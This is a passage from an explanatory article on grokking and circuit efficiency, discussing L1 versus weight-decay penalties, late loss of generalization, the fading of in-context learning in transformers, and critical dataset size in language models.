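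The right quantity to minimize depends on the task. Suppose we know only that an unknown pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) satisfies 2*a* + *b* = 2. If the true pair is (1, 0), minimizing the L1 norm recovers it, because it has the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution. Minimizing the L2 norm instead gives (0.8, 0.4), whose length is 0.89, compared with 1 for the true pair.

Notsawo and colleagues show the same thing on a larger scale. They used gradient descent to find a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small L1 penalty, the error on the measurements fell quickly and the error on the list fell much later, as in grokking. With weight decay alone, gradient descent could not find the list. When the starting values were large, their slow decay caused a sudden drop in the error, but the result was still wrong, so a sudden late improvement does not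 prove that a network has found the rule.

The failure is consistent with Varma and colleagues' reasoning, because their second ingredient is missing: the true solution does not have the lowest weight decay penalty. It also suggests that the critical amount of data depends on the penalty. Thirty measurements were enough with the L1 penalty, whereas the ordinary norm generally needs all 100. These experiments still fit the idea that training eventually settles on a solution with a low penalty, but the penalty is no longer parameter norm. They are evidence against using parameter norm as a general indicator of generalization.

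The theorem on dividing strength between circuits also covers a change in the form of the penalty. Replacing weight decay with an L1 penalty lowers the threshold for κ from 2 to 1. Two circuits with a κ of 1.2 would share strength under weight decay, but under L1 the more efficient one would get all of it. If real circuits behave at all like this, semi-grokking should be rarer with an L1 penalty. This would be worth testing because it would show whether the form of the penalty matters, not just its presence.

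The L1 penalty does not always lead to grokking, and Nanda and colleagues consistently failed to get it with transformers. Prieto and colleagues suggest this is because scaling up the logits makes large weights grow more than small ones. Weight decay counters this growth by shrinking weights in the same proportion, but the L1 penalty shrinks every weight with the same force, which may be too weak to hold back the largest ones.

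Depth can apparently replace an explicit penalty. Notsawo and colleagues report that deeper linear networks find sparse or low-rank solutions without one, because gradient descent is biased toward them. This is an example of the implicit regularization that Varma and colleagues invoke, although their own experiments use transformers and a different rule.

### Losing the rule on unchanged data

Two studies from 2026 report networks that grok and later lose their generalization, even though no training data is removed. One, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network without weight decay on a small set of handwritten digit images. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million and fell to about 50% by ten million, still above the 10% expected from guessing. Training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular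 addition also lost its generalization late in training.

The study connects the loss of test accuracy to abnormally large entries in the weight matrices. To find them, it shuffles the entries of a matrix and compares the result with what chance would produce. Shuffling destroys any pattern spread over many weights, so an outlier that remains usually comes from a few extreme values. Such outliers accumulated as test accuracy fell. In the digit network, weight decay reduced both the outliers and the drop in accuracy. The parameter norm did not predict the collapse.

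This collapse occurs without weight decay, so it falls outside the theory that Varma and colleagues tested. It is a bigger problem for their reply about implicit regularization. If gradient descent still favors the generalizing circuit without weight decay, the network should not later lose that circuit. Either something else overcomes this preference after millions of steps, or gradient descent does not always favor the generalizing circuit.

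The second study, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), does use weight decay. Verma, an independent researcher and a different person from Varma, trained four-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97. Almost no network grokked at the lowest weight decay settings. At 0.1 nearly all did, after about 1,090 epochs, and at 2 they needed only 83. At 10 training failed in another way, and all the attention heads, which move information between positions, ended up with identical patterns.

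Verma estimates the boundary between memorizing and grokking at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. The boundary applies to a fixed length of training, so networks with less weight decay might still grok if trained longer. In three other kinds of network, the estimates ranged from 0.014 to 0.051. The study does not claim that weight decay is necessary for generalization.

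Its longer runs are more troubling for the theory. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four settings:

| Weight decay | Networks that kept their generalization |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 |

Four of the 20 networks lost the rule, even though weight decay was on and the training set never changed. These networks trained on half of the table, far more than the 12% from which one of Varma and colleagues' runs eventually reached full accuracy. The theory predicts that they should keep the rule once training has settled. Verma calls the problem a fragility that depends on the seed. Five runs per setting are too few to show whether the strength of weight decay matters.

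| | Training data | Weight decay | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrokking | Reduced below the critical size | On | The network returns to memorizing |
| Late collapse in the digit network | Unchanged | Off | Nothing, without a further assumption |
| Late collapse in Verma's runs | Unchanged | On | The network keeps the rule |

Verma's four failures would contradict the theory only if the networks had moved to a solution with lower total loss. An unstable step may have caused the collapse instead, since these networks were trained on batches of 512 examples rather than the whole training set. Comparing the total loss before and after the collapse would help to decide. If the loss was lower afterwards, the networks had found a better solution that doesn't use the rule, which the theory rules out for a large training set. A higher loss would point to instability, and the network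 should then recover with more training.

### Looking for ungrokking without weight decay

Looking for ungrokking in a network that grokked without weight decay, as Filan proposed to Varma, would test the extended theory more directly. Varma did not mention a result when Filan asked whether he had tested this.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which cost takes the place of parameter norm. Varma suggested several to Filan:

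- the number of weights or the amount of other capacity that a circuit uses,
- how well it withstands interference from other circuits,
- how well it works when dropout switches off some of the neurons,
- how likely training is to find it from a random start.

Filan pointed out that gradient descent may be worse at optimizing some properties, such as resistance to dropout, than at reducing the norm, because they do not change as smoothly with the weights. A network could then fail to ungrok even though a more efficient memorizing circuit exists. Varma's alternative to varying the dataset was to vary the size of the network, but a network is hard to shrink after training.

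The earlier calculation also suggests that a negative result without weight decay would be very weak evidence against the theory. Suppose that on the reduced dataset the memorizing circuit needs only half the norm of the generalizing one. Without weight decay, nothing weakens the generalizing circuit, so the memorizing circuit has to outgrow it, and would catch up only when the total strength had roughly tripled. Ordinary softmax would probably reach its rounding limit first, and the network would keep relying on the generalizing circuit whether or not the theory is right.

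Prieto and colleagues' methods offer a way around this problem. StableMax lets the logits keep growing. Removing the part of each gradient that points along the weights should work better still, because it keeps the norm nearly fixed, so the memorizing circuit can grow only if the generalizing one shrinks. If efficiency drives the competition, a grokked network trained this way on a few hundred pairs should lose the rule, and do so sooner than with StableMax alone. If it kept the rule through a very long run without rounding errors, the claim that gradient descent, like weight decay, favors efficient circuits would be much harder to defend.

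## Evidence from other tasks: learning from context and language data

Most of the experiments so far use arithmetic or similar puzzles, in which a compact rule competes with a lookup table. The closest parallel outside such puzzles is how transformers respond to a prompt that contains solved examples. A transformer can work out the answer from those examples (in-context learning) or rely on associations stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning). In-weights learning is the counterpart of memorization. In-context learning is more general because it still works when the prompt pairs familiar items with new labels.

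### A general method that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that either method can solve. (The first author, Aaditya Singh, is a different person from the Singh of the distillation study.) Each training sequence had eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture, the query, whose label the network had to predict. The main experiment used 1,600 characters with 20 pictures each. Three of the eight labeled pictures showed the query's character, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could learn all 1,600 labels by heart. Two tests told the methods apart:

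| Sequence | Labeled pictures in the prompt | Method that works |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Include the query's character with its usual label | Either |
| In-context test | Include the query's character, labeled 0 or 1 at random for each sequence | In-context only |
| In-weights test | Do not include the query's character | In-weights only |

The 12-layer transformer learned the general method first. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the drop in in-context accuracy. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the drop because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Deeper networks showed the same pattern. Networks given word representations from language models instead of pictures also showed it whenever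 they learned in context at all.

Singh and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, so they tested whether regularization would prevent it by adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. As they increased the multiplier, in-context learning faded more slowly until it no longer faded during the runs, and in-weights learning rose and fell instead. When the multiplier exceeded 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed.

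Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not stop the decline, but weight decay on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reduced it. Earlier research had found that transformers store learned associations mainly in the feed-forward layers, so weight decay there probably worked by penalizing the weights used for memorization.

### Does efficiency explain the effect?

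Varma and colleagues hypothesize that circuit efficiency explains these results. In-context learning often depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Copying in this way is a generalizing algorithm, so with a large enough dataset, weight decay should favor it over stored labels.

Singh and colleagues likewise concluded that the in-context circuit has the lower norm, but they inferred this from the effect of the penalty. Unlike Varma and colleagues in their work on addition, they did not measure how much norm each circuit needs to produce logits of a given size.

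In modular addition, both circuits can make the training loss arbitrarily small, but here the training loss seems to favor in-weights learning, which wins when there is no penalty. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention never picks out the matching picture perfectly, so in-context answers remain slightly less certain than memorized ones.

If so, the amount of weight decay should matter. Let $\ell_C$ and $\ell_W$ be the cross-entropy losses that the in-context and in-weights circuits reach, and $P_C$ and $P_W$ their norms, and treat all four as fixed for simplicity. The in-context circuit has the lower total loss only if

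$$\alpha>\frac{2\,(\ell_C-\ell_W)}{P_W^2-P_C^2}$$

For example, if its cross-entropy is higher by 0.001 and its squared norm is 300 instead of 500, α has to exceed 0.00001. The theory of grokking has no such minimum. The gradual effect of the penalty in the experiments is compatible with a minimum, but it could also mean that weak penalties only delay the disappearance of in-context learning until after the run ends.

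In-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters than with 1,600. This fits the idea that a larger lookup table requires larger weights. However, these runs did not use weight decay, and each character appeared only an eighth as often, which may have made its label slower to memorize. A more direct test of the efficiency hypothesis would keep weight decay on, start from a network that has learned the in-context method, and remove characters to see whether it goes back to stored labels, which would be the equivalent of ungrokking.

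Norm may not be the only scarce resource the two methods compete for. In networks that represented each item with more numbers, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more gently. Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data that could be solved only by in-context learning or only by in-weights learning. There, the larger representations consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They therefore attribute the gentler decline to reduced competition for the space in which layers pass information to one another.

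### Competing circuits that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later examined what replaces in-context learning. They reproduced its rise and fall in a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads. Each prompt had two labeled pictures, drawn from 12,800 characters.

The network's final method was a hybrid. It had stored associations between characters and labels, but used them only to choose between the labels in the prompt. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong picture, the network chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was absent, it picked the right one from all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time. The "memorizing" circuit is therefore not a full lookup table, and a comparison of norms would have to measure the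 norm of the hybrid.

The hybrid and the in-context method use the same second layer, which attends to a label and copies it to the output. Singh and colleagues showed this by taking copies of the network from throughout training and replacing each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. Copies from after an early plateau behaved almost the same as the originals. The two methods differ in the first layer, which adds information about the preceding picture to each label in the in-context method but attends to the label itself in the hybrid.

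Sharing can also help the circuit that later loses. On data that only in-context learning could solve, training stalled for a long time, but it went quickly when the network received the second layer from the end of an ordinary run, in which the hybrid had won. Second layers from networks trained only on the hybrid task also helped, but only when taken from the middle of training, between about 10 million and 32 million sequences.

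Singh and colleagues condensed this into a small model with four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The in-context circuit needs *a*, *b* and *c* to reach their target values, and the hybrid needs *d*, *b* and *c*. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the squared errors of the two circuits, the loss is

$$L=(E_1+\mu)\,E_2+\lambda\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2$$

The last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. If μ is positive, the loss can reach zero only if the hybrid is perfect and *a* has disappeared. In the simulations, *d* has 160 entries and *a* has only 20, so the in-context circuit forms first and fades once the hybrid catches up. If μ is zero, either circuit can bring the loss to zero, and the one that forms faster remains permanently.

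If in-context learning loses because its match is imperfect, as in the model, a perfect match should save it. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting a picture identical to the query in the prompt, and in-context learning persisted. In a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, it showed no sign of decline, but fading in that network is so slow that they could not follow it to the end even without the identical picture.

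This result makes efficiency less necessary as an explanation, because improving the fit preserved the general method without any change to weight decay, but it does not rule efficiency out. In the inequality above, the required α falls to zero when the losses are equal, so both a better fit and a stronger penalty should favor in-context learning. The study did not compare the circuits' norms or test weight decay. The result also adds to the evidence against treating circuits as separate, since the two competing circuits here depend on the same half of the network.

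The general method is also learned first here, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Varma and colleagues' third ingredient for grokking was a generalizing circuit that forms more slowly than the memorizing one.

### Trading fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, described the competition with a formula that predicts a transformer's answers. The simplest of their three kinds of task uses urns, each containing several types of ball in its own proportions. The network receives a sequence of draws from one urn and has to predict the next ball. Training uses a fixed collection of *D* urns, where *D* corresponds to dataset size.

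The best memorizing method works out which of the *D* known urns the draws probably came from. The best generalizing method assumes that any proportions are possible and estimates them by counting. With *m* types of ball, and $n_j$ balls of type *j* among *n* draws, it gives type *j* a probability of

$$\frac{n_j+1}{n+m}$$

This works for any urn, but on the training urns memorization is usually more accurate because it uses the fact that only *D* urns exist.

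Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing method, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, they first generalized and then shifted to memorizing as training went on, much as in the picture experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns with a single expression for the odds of memorizing (*M*) over generalizing (*G*) after *N* training steps:

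$$\log\frac{p_M}{p_G}=\gamma N^{1-a}\,(L_G-L_M)-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\,b}-K_G^{\,b}\bigr)$$

Here *L* is a method's average loss on the training tasks and *K* is its complexity. The first term is the evidence for memorization from its better fit, which accumulates during training. The second term penalizes memorization for its greater complexity. The network's predicted answer is the average of the two methods' answers, weighted by $p_M$ and $p_G$. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each method and took the smallest file size.

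Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only γ, *a* and *b*, using part of the results from 11 training runs at a time. The formula closely matched the transformers' answers, including under conditions not used for fitting. In the linear regression task, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. This is strong evidence for some trade-off between fit and simplicity, but not for parameter norm as the measure of simplicity, because the length of a compressed program need not increase with the size of a network's weights. They regard their assumption of a simple link between a program's complexity and how hard it is for a transformer to implement as a crucial limitation.

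The crossover resembles the critical dataset size. A longer list of urns makes the memorizing method more complex and leaves the counting method unchanged, just as more training pairs raise the norm of a memorizing circuit but not of a generalizing one. If both methods fitted the training data equally well, the first term would vanish and the odds would be even when

$$K_M(D)=K_G$$

This has the same form as the condition for the critical dataset size, with complexity in place of norm, and it does not depend on the length of training.

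In the actual experiments, memorization fits better, so the crossover depends on the length of training as well as on the number of tasks. Setting the odds to even gives the time at which memorization takes over:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\,b}-K_G^{\,b})}{\gamma\,(L_G-L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

More tasks raise the numerator and shrink the denominator, because a longer list of urns more closely resembles the full range of possibilities. The exponent is larger than 1, so it magnifies both effects. If *a* were 0.5, for example, a fourfold increase in the fraction would make the wait 16 times as long. In the urn experiments, the wait did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

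| | Critical dataset size | Crossover in the urn experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of memorization | Parameter norm | Length of a compressed program |
| Fit to the training data | Equal for both circuits | Better for memorization |
| Effect of longer training | None once training has settled | Memorization wins at larger numbers of tasks |
| Typical order | Memorizing, then generalizing | Generalizing, then memorizing |

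The order is reversed because the two theories weigh simplicity differently. Weight decay applies a constant penalty relative to the average loss, however long training lasts. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty is fixed while evidence about fit accumulates, so the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty. The formula also doesn't represent the slow formation of a generalizing circuit, so it cannot produce the delay in grokking.

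### Critical data size in language models

The studies of learning from context use synthetic tasks. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Xuekai Zhu and colleagues looked for a threshold in the amount of training data using ordinary text. Besides studying modular addition, they trained small transformers to tell positive from negative reviews, using film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. They also included a case study on following written instructions.

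The experiment on IMDB reviews produced grokking by using starting weights ten times their usual size and weak weight decay, a method adapted from Liu and colleagues. Training accuracy soon approached 100%, while test accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%. The delay is partly due to the setup, since weight decay needs time to shrink such large weights.

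They then trained on random subsets of different sizes. Their critical size is the smallest number of examples *n* at which a network has learned the training data and its expected test accuracy reaches a chosen level ε:

$$\min\{\,n:\ \mathbb{E}[\text{test accuracy}]\ge\varepsilon\,\}$$

In practice, they looked for a peak in the number of steps a network needs to generalize. For modular addition, this number peaked at about 3,500, and networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 pairs stayed below 50% accuracy in these short runs.

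The definition of critical dataset size uses accuracy, not efficiency. For text, even the accuracy threshold was not sharp. On IMDB, networks trained on less data than the supposed critical size still reached about 67% accuracy, compared with about 80% above it. On Yelp, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets contain more correlations for a network to learn and that language needs more complex representations than arithmetic.

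On IMDB, larger networks needed more data to generalize. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly found that widening the feed-forward layers favored memorization, which the fitted formula captured as a weaker penalty on complexity. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for modular addition, where the critical dataset size fell as networks got wider. The theory of circuit efficiency does not settle which is right. In 2023, Shah thought the critical size might change with network size, but he did not predict how. He warned that such a result could reverse if another setting, such as the learning rate, were also adjusted.

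### From two circuits to many

Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic tasks too, but with many circuits involved rather than a contest between two. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other abilities, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. Such tasks also lack the gap between a lookup table and a general rule that their explanation for modular addition relies on. A network can often judge a film review's verdict from a few words such as "awful", so it can improve in small steps, and semi-grokking should be rare.

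Efficiency itself is also harder to define when a circuit gets some training examples wrong. Take a circuit that chooses between two answers with the same margin *m* every time and is right on 80% of the examples. Its average loss is

$$0.8\,\log(1+e^{-m})+0.2\,\log(1+e^{m})$$

The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.39, where it equals 0.50. Beyond that point, larger logits increase the loss, even without weight decay. A circuit that is right more often can reach losses that this one cannot reach at any norm, so comparing their norms at equal logits no longer shows which one training should favor.

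Even so, Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency could explain why networks large enough to memorize random labels still generalize well. With weight decay and enough data, generalizing circuits may usually be more efficient than memorizing ones. The researchers hope others will study efficiency in more realistic settings.

The research was part of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In a 2023 reply to readers, Shah wrote that the project had taken longer than expected and was "less useful for alignment than we hoped". He added that this was not very surprising. From the start, the team had expected basic research on how deep learning works to be useful only occasionally, or to need much more progress before it helped with practical proposals.
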